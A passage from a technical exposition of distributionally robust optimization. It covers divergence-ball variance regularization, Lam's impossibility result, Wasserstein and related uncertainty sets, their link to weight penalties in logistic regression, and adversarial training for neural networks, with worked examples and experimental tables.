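The two objectives also differ when the penalty is large. Suppose model A has losses 0 and 1 on two equally likely examples, and model B has a loss of 1 on both. A is clearly better, but with ρ = 1 the mean plus √(2ρ × variance) is 1.21 for A and 1 for B, because A's lower loss on one example increases its variance. The robust loss of A cannot exceed its largest loss, which is 1, so the robust objective never ranks A below B. The two formulas differ here because the robust objective does not allow negative weights.

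### What a radius of ρ/n guarantees

Now let the deployment data come from the training distribution, so that the ball has to cover only sampling error. With a radius of ρ/n, the variance expansion becomes

$$\bar\ell+\sqrt{2\rho}\;\frac{s}{\sqrt n}.$$

s/√n is the standard error of the average loss, so setting ρ = 2 means judging each model by its average loss plus two standard errors. If the losses span a range of width M, the exact robust loss is at most 2Mρ/n below the value this formula gives.

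Ordinary training compares models by averages that are off by about one standard error, and the error is larger for models whose losses vary more. Such a model can look best by luck. Adding the penalty makes luck less likely to decide the choice, and Duchi and Namkoong turn this idea into a certificate. For a linear model with d parameters and losses between 0 and M, the robust solution θ̂ satisfies

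$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\hat\theta)]\ \le\ \text{its robust loss}+O\Big(\frac{M\rho}{n}\Big)\ \le\ \min_\theta\Big\{\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta)]+2\sqrt{\frac{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell(\theta))}{n}}\Big\}+\frac{11M\rho}{n}$$

with high probability. The first inequality bounds the unknown expected loss by the number that training has just minimized, plus a small correction. The second compares θ̂ with every other model. If some model has both a low expected loss and a low variance, θ̂ is nearly as good, with an excess of order ρ/n instead of the usual 1/√n.

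The theorem's constants are large. It requires ρ to be at least 22, a penalty of nearly seven standard errors. Even at ρ = 22, the last term exceeds M, the largest possible loss, unless n is above 246. To keep the probability of failure small, ρ must also grow in proportion to d log n. In Duchi and Namkoong's experiments, the robust loss clearly overestimated the loss on test data.

### An example where ordinary training is slower

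To show that the faster rate can be achieved, they constructed a median-estimation problem. An observation x is 0 with a small probability δ and otherwise −1 or 1 with equal probability. The loss is |θ − x| − |x|. The optimal θ is 0, and any other θ between −1 and 1 has an expected excess loss of δ|θ|.

With n = 10,000 and δ = 1/√n = 0.01, the sample contains about 100 zeros, and the numbers of 1s and −1s typically differ by about 100 by chance. In nearly a third of samples, the difference exceeds the number of zeros, so ordinary training returns 1 or −1 and has an excess loss of 0.01.

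The answer 0 has zero loss on every observation, so its loss is zero under any reweighting. The answer 1 has a loss of −1 on nearly half the observations and 1 on the rest, so its standard deviation is about 1. With ρ = 3 log n, its penalty is about 0.074. The answer 1 would have a lower robust loss than 0 only if its average loss fell more than eight standard errors below its expected value, which practically never happens.

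In general, Duchi and Namkoong prove that the robust solution has an excess loss of at most 45 log n / n with probability at least 1 − 4/n, while ordinary training has an excess loss of at least 1/√n with a probability that does not vanish as n grows. They call the example specially constructed, and it has two unusual features. The loss has a kink at each possible observation, so a few extra 1s can move the ordinary answer from 0 to 1. The loss also has no variance at the best answer.

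### Rare classes

On real data, the main effect was on rare classes. Duchi and Namkoong trained logistic classifiers to predict whether HIV cleaves a given string of amino acids. Of the 6,590 strings in the dataset, 1,360 were cleaved. They averaged the results over 50 random splits, each with 5,931 training examples:

| ρ | Radius ρ/n | Test error | Error on cleaved | Error on uncleaved | Logistic loss |
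|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 0 | 6.39% | 18.79% | 3.17% | 0.171 |
| 100 | 0.017 | 5.92% | 17.04% | 3.02% | 0.176 |
| 1,000 | 0.17 | 5.92% | 16.33% | 3.20% | 0.194 |
| 10,000 | 1.7 | 5.67% | 14.65% | 3.32% | 0.303 |

Ordinary training does poorly on the cleaved strings, and these errors make the loss vary. The robust classifier reduces this variation by making fewer errors on the cleaved strings, and it does almost as well as ordinary training on the common class.

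The theory of small balls does not explain the bottom row, though. A radius of 1.7 is far larger than sampling error requires, and a ball of that size includes a shift that raises the share of cleaved strings from 21% to about 95%. This looks more like protection against a change in class proportions than variance regularization. The logistic loss, which the classifiers were supposed to keep low, also rose by more than three quarters on the test data while the error rate fell. Duchi and Namkoong report that they cannot explain this.

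They found a similar pattern with Reuters news articles, training on about 80,000 documents at a time. Economics was the rarest of four categories, with 15% of documents. The ordinary classifier found 67.6% of the economics articles, and the robust classifier with ρ = 100,000 found 76.8%. Precision, the share of articles labeled economics that belonged in that category, fell from 89.0% to 86.6%. Raising ρ to 1,000,000 increased the percentage of economics articles found by only three more points and lowered precision to 74.8%.

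### Confidence intervals from the same ball

The variance expansion also gives the radius an exact statistical meaning. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, wanted a confidence interval for the lowest expected loss that any model can achieve under P. For the upper end they take the smallest robust loss. For the lower end they let a friendly opponent choose the distribution in the ball, so that the best achievable loss is as low as possible. In the scaling of the divergence used here, the interval has 95% coverage in the limit of large samples if the radius is

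$$\frac{\chi^2_{1,\,0.95}}{2n}=\frac{1.92}{n}.$$

With this radius, the variance expansion gives the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which is the usual normal interval. If 100 examples have the same mix of losses as the five above, the interval for one fixed model runs from 0.79 to 1.21.

The method extends Art Owen's *empirical likelihood*, which builds confidence regions from balls of the KL divergence with its arguments exchanged. Duchi and colleagues allow any f-divergence that is smooth near a likelihood ratio of 1, since all such functions resemble a parabola there and small balls depend only on that shape. Unlike the usual normal interval, theirs never extends below zero when losses cannot be negative, and it needs no separate variance estimate. They also treat data from a Markov chain, where successive observations depend on each other. The interval's coverage then changes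 because the sample variance no longer correctly measures the error of the average.

This radius is smaller than the one that Ben-Tal and colleagues derived. For a newsvendor with five levels of demand and 100 days of records, their radius is 0.047 and the interval's is 0.019. Theirs is larger because their ball must contain all five true probabilities at once, while the interval has to cover only one number. With 50 levels of demand, their radius would be much larger, but the interval's would stay the same. The interval can also be valid when the true distribution lies outside the ball. This happens when demand is continuous, because no reweighting of recorded values can equal a continuous distribution.

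The result assumes that the best model is unique. When several models tie, the coverage can differ from 95%, and the correct value is hard to compute.

### Lam's impossibility result

A reliable upper bound on the loss helps someone plan for that loss, but it does not improve the chosen model. Lam (2021), in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization*, proved that for smooth problems with a fixed number of parameters and a large sample, robust training does not lower the true expected loss when there is no distribution shift.

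The argument is easiest to follow with one parameter. Near the best value θ*, the expected loss looks like a parabola with some curvature h, so an estimate that misses θ* by e has an excess loss of he²/2. Ordinary training misses by about Y/√n, where Y is a normal variable with mean zero. A robust set with a radius proportional to 1/n shifts the estimate by a further b/√n, for some constant b. Multiplied by n, the excess loss is then

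$$\tfrac12 h(Y+b)^2=\tfrac12hY^2+\tfrac12hb^2+hbY.$$

On the right, hY²/2 is the excess loss of ordinary training, and hb²/2 is a positive constant. The remaining term, hbY, has mean zero even when the size of Y is known, because Y and −Y are equally likely. Robust training therefore raises the average excess loss by hb²/2 and makes the loss more variable. If b is half the standard deviation of Y, the average excess loss rises by a quarter.

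Other radii don't help. If the radius shrinks faster than 1/n, the shift disappears in the limit and the two methods perform alike. If it shrinks more slowly, the shift dominates and the excess loss is of a larger order than under ordinary training.

This ranking is called *second-order stochastic dominance*. It means that ordinary training gives a lower or equal expected value for every non-decreasing convex function of the excess loss. Ordinary training is therefore at least as good for people who care only about the average and for people who also dislike unlucky samples. Lam proves the result for divergence balls, a common type of Wasserstein ball, and ordinary penalties on the parameters. The theorem excludes moment sets because their solutions generally do not converge to θ*.

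Statisticians have long known that ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients, can reduce the average error of linear regression, and this seems to contradict the theorem. Lam answers that the improvement is of order 1/n², while the excess loss is of order 1/n, so the gain is negligible in a large sample.

Duchi and Namkoong had already found a similar effect in smooth problems, where their robust estimator has an additional expected loss of order ρ/n. This loss depends on how steeply the standard deviation of the loss changes near θ*. In a correctly specified linear regression with normal noise, this slope is zero, so robustness adds no expected loss to leading order. The theorem does not cover their median problem because its loss is not smooth, and Lam cites their work as a case where robust training can improve the rate.

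He lists other exceptions. In small samples, some methods consistently beat ordinary training on particular problems, such as inventory control. Penalties that favor sparse solutions can help a great deal when the number of parameters is large relative to the sample, and sharing information across many related problems can also help. These exceptions matter in machine learning, where models often have more parameters than training examples.

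Researchers also disagree about what to measure. Gotoh, Kim and Lim argued that a little robustness is worthwhile because it reduces the variance of the loss much more than it raises the mean. Lam replies that this variance averages out in repeated use, and that anyone averse to risk should build that aversion into the loss function. This is persuasive for a shop that sells newspapers every day, but less so when each loss falls on a different person, because good results for most people do not compensate those who get bad ones.

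The theorem is strong evidence against routinely using a shrinking divergence ball to improve on ordinary training in large, smooth problems. It does not apply to distribution shift, because Lam measures excess loss under the distribution that generated the data.

### Why heavier protection needs more data

With a fixed radius, the learner wants the model with the lowest robust loss around the true distribution P but can compute only the robust loss around the sample. In their later paper on uniform performance, Duchi and Namkoong work out how fast the gap closes for the Cressie–Read divergences with k > 1. For bounded losses, the excess robust loss shrinks at the rate

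$$n^{-1/\max(k_*,\,2)},\qquad k_*=\frac{k}{k-1},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. They also prove a matching lower bound, so no other method can achieve a faster rate in the worst case.

| k | k\* | Rate | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as much |
| 1.5 | 3 | n^(−1/3) | 8 times |
| 1.25 | 5 | n^(−1/5) | 32 times |
| 1.1 | 11 | n^(−1/11) | 2,048 times |

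Above k = 2 the rate stays at n^(−1/2). Below it, the ball admits more concentrated shifts, and the data requirement grows quickly.

Rare, large losses cause the slowdown. Suppose the loss is M with a small probability p and 0 otherwise. The adversary raises the likelihood ratio L of the bad outcome as far as the budget allows, which for small p means that pLᵏ is roughly k(k − 1)ρ. The robust loss MpL is therefore proportional to p^(1−1/k) = p^(1/k\*). If p = 1/n, a sample of n examples misses the bad outcome about 37% of the time. The learner then sees only zeros and underestimates the robust loss by an amount of order n^(−1/k\*).

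For instance, let one example in a thousand have a loss of 1 and the rest a loss of 0, and let ρ = 0.5. The ordinary expected loss is 0.001, while the robust loss is 0.033 for k = 2 and 0.060 for k = 1.5. A learner whose 1,000 examples happen to miss the rare case would estimate all three at zero. The same missing case therefore causes a trivial error in the ordinary loss and a considerable one in the robust losses.

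These rates apply to the hardest distribution for each sample size. For a fixed distribution, Duchi and Namkoong show that the robust parameters approach their target at the usual 1/√n rate if the robust loss is smooth enough.

### Hidden groups and large losses

More protection is worthwhile only if it changes the model in a useful way, and sometimes it doesn't change the model at all. For example, if a linear regression is correctly specified and its noise is symmetric with a single peak, the true coefficients minimize the probability that the size of the error exceeds any given threshold. They therefore minimize the robust loss for every f-divergence and every radius.

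The answer does change when hidden groups need different models. Suppose that 90% of the data scatter around 0 and 10% around 10, each with variance 1, and the learner must summarize them with one number under the loss (θ − y)²/2. Ordinary training gives 1, with an expected loss of 1 in the majority and 41 in the minority. As α approaches 0, minimizing CVaR moves the answer to 5, which gives both groups a loss of 13 and raises the average loss from 5 to 13. Duchi and Namkoong prove this convergence for any finite number of such groups.

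They tested the effect on large losses by predicting violent crime rates from 122 attributes of about 2,100 communities. Compared with standard penalties on the coefficients, the chi-square ball gave a similar or slightly higher median error and a much smaller maximum error. As they increased the radius, the median rose slowly and the maximum fell.

On photographs of 120 dog breeds, Duchi and Namkoong counted a prediction as correct if the true breed was among the classifier's top five. Accuracy on the hardest breed rose from 3% with ordinary training to 17% with the robust classifier, and overall accuracy rose from 28% to 38%. Protection against a shift should not improve average accuracy on unshifted data. They suspect that the divergence ball acted partly as a regularizer, and they warn against drawing firm conclusions from this experiment.

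Their digit experiment is more informative because it varies how much information the training data contain about the shift. They replaced between 0% and 10% of 60,000 handwritten training digits with typed ones and tested only on typed digits. They trained linear classifiers on features from a small neural network, and the robust version used a chi-square ball with ρ = 50.

| Typed share in training | Ordinary, all digits | Robust, all digits | Ordinary, digit 9 | Robust, digit 9 |
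|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.35% | 16.78% | 30.12% | 25.98% |
| 0.1% | 12.14% | 10.40% | 21.95% | 17.03% |
| 1% | 6.01% | 5.18% | 10.73% | 5.81% |
| 10% | 2.10% | 0.61% | 3.44% | 0.59% |

On handwritten digits, the error stayed below 1% throughout, and robustness raised it by at most 0.2 points. Robustness reduced the error on typed digits, but only modestly when there were few typed examples. When typed digits make up 1% of training, a radius of 50 is just large enough to include the all-typed distribution, yet the overall error on typed digits fell by less than a point. The adversary can put the weight on hard handwritten digits instead, and Duchi and Namkoong likewise suspect that the gains were small because the test data differed from the worst case.

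Because the training data contained no typed digits, no radius would have made the divergence ball include the test distribution. The robust classifier was still slightly better overall than the one trained ordinarily, but its error on the digit 6 was higher, at 38.4% compared with 35.6%.

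## Wasserstein balls and inputs absent from the data (mid-2010s)

The adversary in a divergence ball can only reweight recorded examples, so the ball contains no continuous distribution. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) points out that a KL ball around a sample of continuous measurements contains the true distribution with probability 0, however large the sample.

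One could also let the adversary put probability on new examples at a fixed penalty. Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023) note in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* that such a ball contains either no continuous distribution or every distribution, depending on its radius. The penalty does not depend on how far a new example lies from the recorded ones, so it is the same for a photograph with one altered pixel as for random noise.

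Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, met the same problem in insurance. Analysts often approximate an insurer's reserve by Brownian motion, a continuous random path, to make the probability of ruin easy to compute. The real reserve grows steadily between claims and drops with each one. The two paths can look nearly the same on a chart, but no likelihood ratio exists between the two processes, so a KL ball around the approximation leaves out the real process. The Wasserstein distance avoids this problem because it depends on how far apart the paths are.

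### Transport plans

Let c(z, z′) be the *transport cost* of moving one unit of probability from example z to example z′, with no charge for staying put. A *transport plan* π states how much probability goes from each z to each z′. The amounts that leave each place must add up to the first distribution P, and the amounts that arrive must add up to the second distribution Q. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

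$$W(P,Q)=\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\big[c(z,z')\big].$$

Suppose a newsvendor recorded a demand of 100 papers on half the days and 120 on the other half, and next year's demand will be 110 or 150 with equal probability. Moving 100 to 110 and 120 to 150 changes demand by 20 papers on average. Moving 100 to 150 and 120 to 110 changes it by 30, so the Wasserstein distance is the smaller figure, 20. If next year's demand were 101 or 121 instead, the distance would be 1. The KL and chi-square divergences are infinite in both cases because none of next year's demand levels appear in the records.

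When the transport cost is an ordinary distance, W(P, Q) also equals, by a theorem of Kantorovich and Rubinstein, the largest difference in expectation between P and Q for any function that changes by at most one per unit of distance. If a model's loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, its expected loss under any Q in a Wasserstein ball of radius ε around the training data is therefore at most Lε above its average training loss.

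### A price for each unit of movement

Pflug and Wozabal used Wasserstein balls for portfolio choice in 2007, but finding the worst distribution meant solving a non-convex problem, with no guarantee of reaching the optimum. As with divergence balls, a dual formula simplifies the search.

The adversary must decide where to send the probability of each training example zᵢ. Let Qᵢ be the distribution of its destination. The problem is

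$$\max_{Q_1,\dots,Q_n}\ \frac1n\sum_i\mathbb{E}_{Q_i}[\ell(z)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac1n\sum_i\mathbb{E}_{Q_i}[c(z_i,z)]\le\varepsilon.$$

Attach a multiplier λ ≥ 0 to the budget. The expression

$$\lambda\varepsilon+\frac1n\sum_i\mathbb{E}_{Q_i}\big[\ell(z)-\lambda c(z_i,z)\big]$$

is at least as large as the adversary's objective for every plan within the budget. An average cannot exceed the largest value, so sending all of an example's probability to its best destination gives an upper bound that no longer involves the Qᵢ. The smallest such bound equals the robust loss:

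$$\max_{Q:\,W(P,Q)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon+\frac1n\sum_i\max_z\big[\ell(z)-\lambda c(z_i,z)\big]\Big\}.$$

The bound replaces each example's loss with the worst loss in its neighborhood after subtracting a penalty of λ per unit of movement. The argument that this bound is exact starts with a very high λ, at which every example stays put. As λ falls, more and more examples move. At the λ where total movement would jump past ε, some examples have two equally good destinations. The adversary can split their probability between the two so that total movement is exactly ε, and the bound then equals the objective.

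Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn proved the formula for losses that are the largest of finitely many concave functions, and showed that the formula then becomes a convex problem of finite size. Blanchet and Murthy proved it for almost any transport cost and any baseline distribution, including distributions of random paths. Gao and Kleywegt released a very similar proof a few days later, for costs that are a power of a distance. Even with the formula, the inner maximum can be hard to find, which matters most for neural networks.

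The transport cost also has to grow at least as fast as the loss. In an example from Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, all the data lie at 0 and the loss is z². If the cost is |z − z′|, moving a share ε/m of the probability to a distance m uses the whole budget and gives an expected loss of εm. Since m can be arbitrarily large, the robust loss is infinite for every positive radius. With the squared distance as the cost, the robust loss is ε.

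### Logistic regression with fixed labels

Logistic regression predicts a label y of 1 or −1 from the sign of a weighted sum β · x. Its loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where the *margin* m = yβ · x is positive when the prediction is right. *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) uses a transport cost that combines a norm of the change in the input with a penalty κ for switching the label. If κ is infinite, the adversary can change only inputs.

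Moving an input by one unit changes the margin by at most the *dual norm* of the weights,

$$\|\beta\|_*=\max_{\|\Delta\|\le1}\beta\cdot\Delta,$$

and the loss rises by at most one for each unit of margin lost. If the price λ is at least ‖β‖∗, movement never pays. If λ is lower, every step gains nearly ‖β‖∗ once the input is far on the wrong side, so the adversary's net gain has no limit. The best price is therefore exactly ‖β‖∗, which gives

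$$\text{robust loss}=\frac1n\sum_i\log\big(1+e^{-y_i\beta\cdot x_i}\big)+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*.$$

For example, take a single input feature with weight 2, and let every training example have a margin of 2. The average loss is 0.127. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives a robust loss of 0.127 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.327. The adversary can spend the budget in different ways:

| Share of probability moved | Distance moved | Expected loss |
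|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1 | 0.153 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.184 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.306 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.325 |

The expected loss approaches 0.327 but never reaches it. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2017) shows that, with labels fixed, the adversary can always approach the worst case by moving an ever smaller share of one training example's probability weight ever farther away. Nobody expects such data in deployment. If the inputs have natural limits, as pixel brightness does, one can restrict the uncertainty set to distributions over possible inputs. The formula above then gives only an upper bound.

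### What this implies about ordinary regularization

Penalties on the size of the weights were a standard remedy for overfitting long before this result, and practitioners usually chose them by trial and error. Under the equivalence, the penalty's coefficient is the radius of a Wasserstein ball, and the transport cost determines its norm. For weights of 3 and −4, the penalty is 5ε if the cost is the Euclidean distance. If the cost is the largest change in any one feature, the adversary can change both features by the same amount at the same transport cost as changing one. The penalty is then 7ε, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, as in the lasso. If the cost is the sum of the absolute changes, the penalty is 4ε.

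The more common squared penalty does not have this form, but Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues note that for every radius of a Euclidean ball, some coefficient on the squared penalty gives the same classifier, and vice versa. Many people who have trained a regularized logistic classifier have therefore already solved a Wasserstein robust problem. Tuning the penalty can also produce every classifier that the robust problem with fixed labels yields.

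In the newsvendor problem, a Wasserstein ball may not change the decision. On a day with leftover papers, the vendor loses the selling price v for each unit that demand falls. The adversary therefore lowers demand on those days, which raises the expected loss by vε. If ε is small enough for the adversary to use all of it on those days, this increase is the same for every order near the original optimum. The best order then stays the same, and only the vendor's profit forecast falls.

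The assumption of fixed labels is also questionable because, as Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues point out in both papers, recorded labels are seldom free of error. With a finite κ, the adversary can switch labels too. Switching the label of an example with margin m raises its logistic loss by m, so the adversary does so whenever m exceeds λκ. The robust loss then contains one more term, the average of (m − λκ)₊, which penalizes very confident predictions.

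Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues compared the versions on six small classification tasks, three of them with handwritten digits. Across 100 trials, the norm penalty raised average accuracy by 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points over plain logistic regression. Allowing label changes with κ = 1 added another 0.3 to 1.0 points. The test data came from the same source as the training data, so these gains reflect less overfitting and don't measure robustness to shift.

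### Reweighting and movement on one dataset

A divergence ball contains only distributions that reweight the training examples, while a Wasserstein ball also contains distributions that include inputs absent from the data. This difference matters in a simplified version of the waterbird problem. Each of 100 training images has a shape feature and a background feature, with signs chosen so that a positive value points to the correct label. The shape feature is always 1. The background feature is 2 if the background matches the bird and −2 if it doesn't. Model S gives the shape a weight of 2 and ignores the background, while model B gives the background a weight of 2 and ignores the shape.

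In one version of the data, a single image has a mismatched background. In the other version, all the backgrounds match. The table gives each model's logistic loss, with ε = 0.1 and labels fixed for the Wasserstein balls:

| Set | S, one mismatch | B, one mismatch | S, no mismatch | B, no mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training distribution | 0.127 | 0.058 | 0.127 | 0.018 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 0.127 | 0.218 | 0.127 | 0.018 |
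| Wasserstein, equal costs | 0.327 | 0.258 | 0.327 | 0.218 |
| Wasserstein, background moves at one fifth of the cost | 0.327 | 1.058 | 0.327 | 1.018 |

Ordinary training selects B in both versions. CVaR switches to S if the data include one mismatched image that it can weight. Without that image, each model's loss is the same on every image, so a divergence ball of any radius leaves the ranking unchanged.

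The Wasserstein ball with equal costs adds 0.2 to every entry in the first row and never changes the choice. Its penalty depends only on the weights, so it is the same whichever images the model gets wrong. A ball that allows new inputs can therefore be less useful for a rare group than one that only reweights the data.

Lowering the transport cost of background changes makes S the choice in both versions. Suppose also that the background feature stays between −2 and 2 and the shape feature between −1 and 1. In the data without mismatches, the worst distribution for B then reverses the background of one image in eight, giving B a robust loss of 0.518, compared with 0.227 for S. This distribution includes the mismatched images that the training data lacked, but only because somebody decided that backgrounds change more easily than birds, and these images contain no evidence for that.

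### From n^(−1/d) to n^(−1/2)

Wasserstein balls can contain a continuous distribution, so it makes sense to ask how large the radius must be to include the true one. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn answered with a theorem by Fournier and Guillin. For data with d > 2 dimensions and sufficiently thin tails, the distance between the sample and the true distribution exceeds ε ≤ 1 with probability at most

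$$c_1\,e^{-c_2 n\varepsilon^d},$$

where c₁ and c₂ do not depend on n. A radius of order n^(−1/d) therefore makes the robust loss an upper bound on the expected loss of every model at once, with any chosen confidence.

Halving this radius requires 2^d times as much data, which is about a thousand times as much in ten dimensions and about 10^236 times as much for a digit image of 28 by 28 pixels. The rate cannot be improved for general distributions, because the typical distance from a new point to the nearest of n training points shrinks only as n^(−1/d), and a transport plan has to move the probability at least that far.

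However, a Wasserstein ball can give a valid bound on the loss without containing the true distribution, as can the small divergence balls that give confidence intervals. In logistic regression with fixed labels, the robust loss is the average loss plus ε‖β‖∗, so the bound holds if ε‖β‖∗ exceeds the sampling error of the average loss. With bounded inputs, that error is roughly proportional to the size of the weights and falls as n^(−1/2), so a radius of order n^(−1/2) is enough in any dimension.

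A 2015 simulation by Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues already suggested that the first radius was too cautious. They used ten input features and recorded how often the robust loss was at least as large as the loss on test data. For this to happen 95% of the time, they needed a radius of about 0.2 with 10 examples, 0.02 with 100 and 0.003 with 1,000. A radius proportional to n^(−1/10) would have fallen by only 37% over that range. Accuracy improved as the radius grew until the bound held almost always, and then declined. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn likewise advise choosing the radius by cross-validation or bootstrapping rather than by the formula.

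Blanchet, Kang and Murthy proved that a radius of order n^(−1/2) is right in large samples, even though, as Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues stress, such a ball is too small to contain the true distribution with constant confidence. In the 2017 paper, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues obtain a bound of this order for finite samples if the weights of a linear model stay within set limits. Gao extended finite-sample bounds to more general losses, with some leftover error terms, and Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick later removed those terms for broad classes of models. The n^(−1/2) results generally need a limit on the complexity of the models, whereas a ball that contains the true distribution protects models of any complexity.

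With a fixed radius, the robust loss around the sample has to be close to the robust loss around the true distribution, as with divergence balls. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, prove this for transport costs that earlier results did not cover, including costs that make small movements free and charge only for the distance beyond a threshold. If losses lie between 0 and M, the lowest robust loss on the sample exceeds the true one by 2Dₙ + t or more with probability at most

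$$e^{-2nt^2/M^2},$$

and the same limit applies to falling short. Dₙ measures the complexity of the models and goes to zero as n grows, under suitable conditions. With M = 1, n = 10,000 and t = 0.02, the probability is 0.03%.

### Sets between the two kinds

Several sets combine features of divergence and Wasserstein balls. They differ mainly in what the adversary pays for a new example.

*Kernel distances*, also called maximum mean discrepancy, use a function k(z, z′) that measures how similar two examples are. Staib and Jegelka built uncertainty sets from them in 2019. If z₁ and z₂ are independent draws from P, and z₁′ and z₂′ are independent draws from Q, the squared distance is

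$$\mathbb{E}[k(z_1,z_2)]+\mathbb{E}[k(z_1',z_2')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(z_1,z_1')].$$

With the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖z − z′‖²/2), moving a share p of the probability over a distance u produces a kernel distance of

$$p\,\sqrt{2\big(1-e^{-u^2/2}\big)}.$$

This is 0.89p for a distance of 1 and 1.41p for a distance of 3, and hardly increases after that. Moving probability to nearby examples uses little of the ball's radius, as in a Wasserstein ball, but moving it to very remote examples uses only slightly more than moving it to moderately distant ones. If the loss has no upper limit, the robust loss is therefore infinite unless the inputs are bounded. However, the typical kernel distance between a sample of n points and the true distribution is at most n^(−1/2) in any dimension, so even a small ball can contain the true distribution.

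*Sinkhorn sets* keep the transport cost but also charge the adversary for concentrating probability on a few points. The extra charge is τ times the KL divergence of each Qᵢ from a fixed reference distribution ν, which spreads over the possible inputs. By the calculation that gave the KL dual formula, the worst nearby loss becomes

$$\lambda\tau\log\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\nu}\Big[\exp\Big(\frac{\ell(z)-\lambda c(z_i,z)}{\lambda\tau}\Big)\Big].$$

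This is a soft maximum, in which every point near zᵢ counts and the worst points count most. It approaches the Wasserstein formula as τ goes to zero. For larger τ, the worst-case distribution is a cloud around the data, which is more plausible than a few examples moved far away.

*Smoothed divergences* let the adversary move the data slightly before reweighting them. Liu and colleagues' set contains every distribution Q within a divergence ρ of some distribution R that is within a Wasserstein distance ε of the data. They mostly use the KL divergence with its arguments swapped. For the unsmoothed ball, they show that when the data are uniform on the interval from −1 to 1, every radius has a continuous loss for which, with certainty, some model's true expected loss exceeds its robust loss. With any positive amount of smoothing, the probability of such a failure falls at least as fast as e^(−ρn),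 where n is the sample size, up to factors that matter less as n grows.

This result requires a bounded space of examples but does not limit the complexity of the models. In the finite-sample version, however, one of those factors is exponential in the number of small balls needed to cover the space, and that number is exponential in the dimension d. With many input features, the bound is therefore uninformative at any realistic sample size.

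*Transport-regularized divergences* reverse the order, so that the adversary reweights first and then moves, with one budget for both. In the version that Birrell and Shen analyze, the distance of Q from P is

$$\min_R\ \big\{D_f(R\,\|\,P)+W(R,Q)\big\},$$

where W may use any of their transport costs. The dual formula for a radius ρ is

$$\min_{\lambda>0,\ \eta}\ \Big\{\lambda\rho+\eta+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P\Big[f^*\Big(\frac{\ell_\lambda-\eta}{\lambda}\Big)\Big]\Big\},\qquad \ell_\lambda(z)=\max_{z'}\big[\ell(z')-\lambda c(z,z')\big].$$

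This is the dual formula for divergence balls, with each example's loss replaced by the largest value, over nearby points, of the loss minus a penalty for moving the example there. Birrell and Shen cover classification and give guarantees for a fixed radius that are similar to those for transport alone.

Letting the adversary both reweight images and shift their features can change which model is better, even if neither does alone. In the bird data with one mismatched image, if the adversary can at most double each image's probability, B has a lower robust loss than S (0.098 versus 0.127). If the adversary can instead shift each background feature by up to 0.5 without penalty, B's robust loss is again 0.098. If it can do both, B's robust loss rises to 0.148, and S becomes the better model.

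## Choosing the transport cost for neural networks (from 2017)

For logistic regression with fixed labels, a Wasserstein ball adds a simple penalty to the ordinary loss. Neural networks have no such formula, and the search for the worst point around each training example can have many local maxima. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) gave a condition under which there is only one. Its method made it practical to train networks against small movements of the data, but did not settle which movements should have a low transport cost. That choice matters more for a real distribution shift.

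### A fixed price in place of a fixed radius

In the Wasserstein dual formula, the price λ adjusts until the adversary's total movement uses up the radius ε. Sinha and colleagues instead fix the price at a number γ and let the radius follow from it. The term γε is then a constant, and training minimizes

$$\frac1n\sum_i\max_z\big[\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma\,c(z_i,z)\big].$$

In the experiments with labeled data, the transport cost is the squared Euclidean distance between inputs, and labels cannot change. Each training step draws an example, moves its input by gradient ascent on the bracketed expression, and then updates the model using the moved input in place of the original. With 15 ascent steps per example, training takes five to ten times as long as ordinary training.

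A single input feature is enough to show why the price matters. Suppose that moving the feature by u changes the loss by gu + hu²/2. The adversary's net gain is

$$gu-\Big(\gamma-\frac h2\Big)u^2.$$

If γ is greater than h/2, this is a parabola that peaks at u = g/(2γ − h). If γ is smaller, the adversary gains more the farther it moves the example. With g = 1 and h = 2, the best move is u = 0.5 when γ = 2 and about 0.056 when γ = 10.

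The same reasoning works in any dimension if the slope of the loss changes by at most L per unit of movement. For γ above L/2, the bracket is concave around every example, so gradient ascent quickly finds its only peak. Sinha and colleagues prove that training then approaches a stationary point, where the slope of the robust objective is zero, at the same rate as ordinary training on a smooth loss. The proof does not cover networks with rectified linear units, a common building block whose output has a kink. Finding the worst perturbation for those networks is NP-hard, so Sinha and colleagues recommend smooth alternatives.

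### How small the certified changes are

After training, one can compute the average loss ℓ̂ on the moved examples and the average cost ε̂ of moving them. If P is the true training distribution, then with high probability every radius ε satisfies

$$\max_{Q:\,W(P,Q)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\ \le\ \hat\ell+\gamma(\varepsilon-\hat\varepsilon)+\text{an error of order }1/\sqrt n.$$

This bound, the certificate, is tightest at ε = ε̂, where it equals the average loss on the moved examples plus the error. The error grows with the complexity of the network. Sinha and colleagues leave it out of their plots and concede that it may be too large for security-critical uses.

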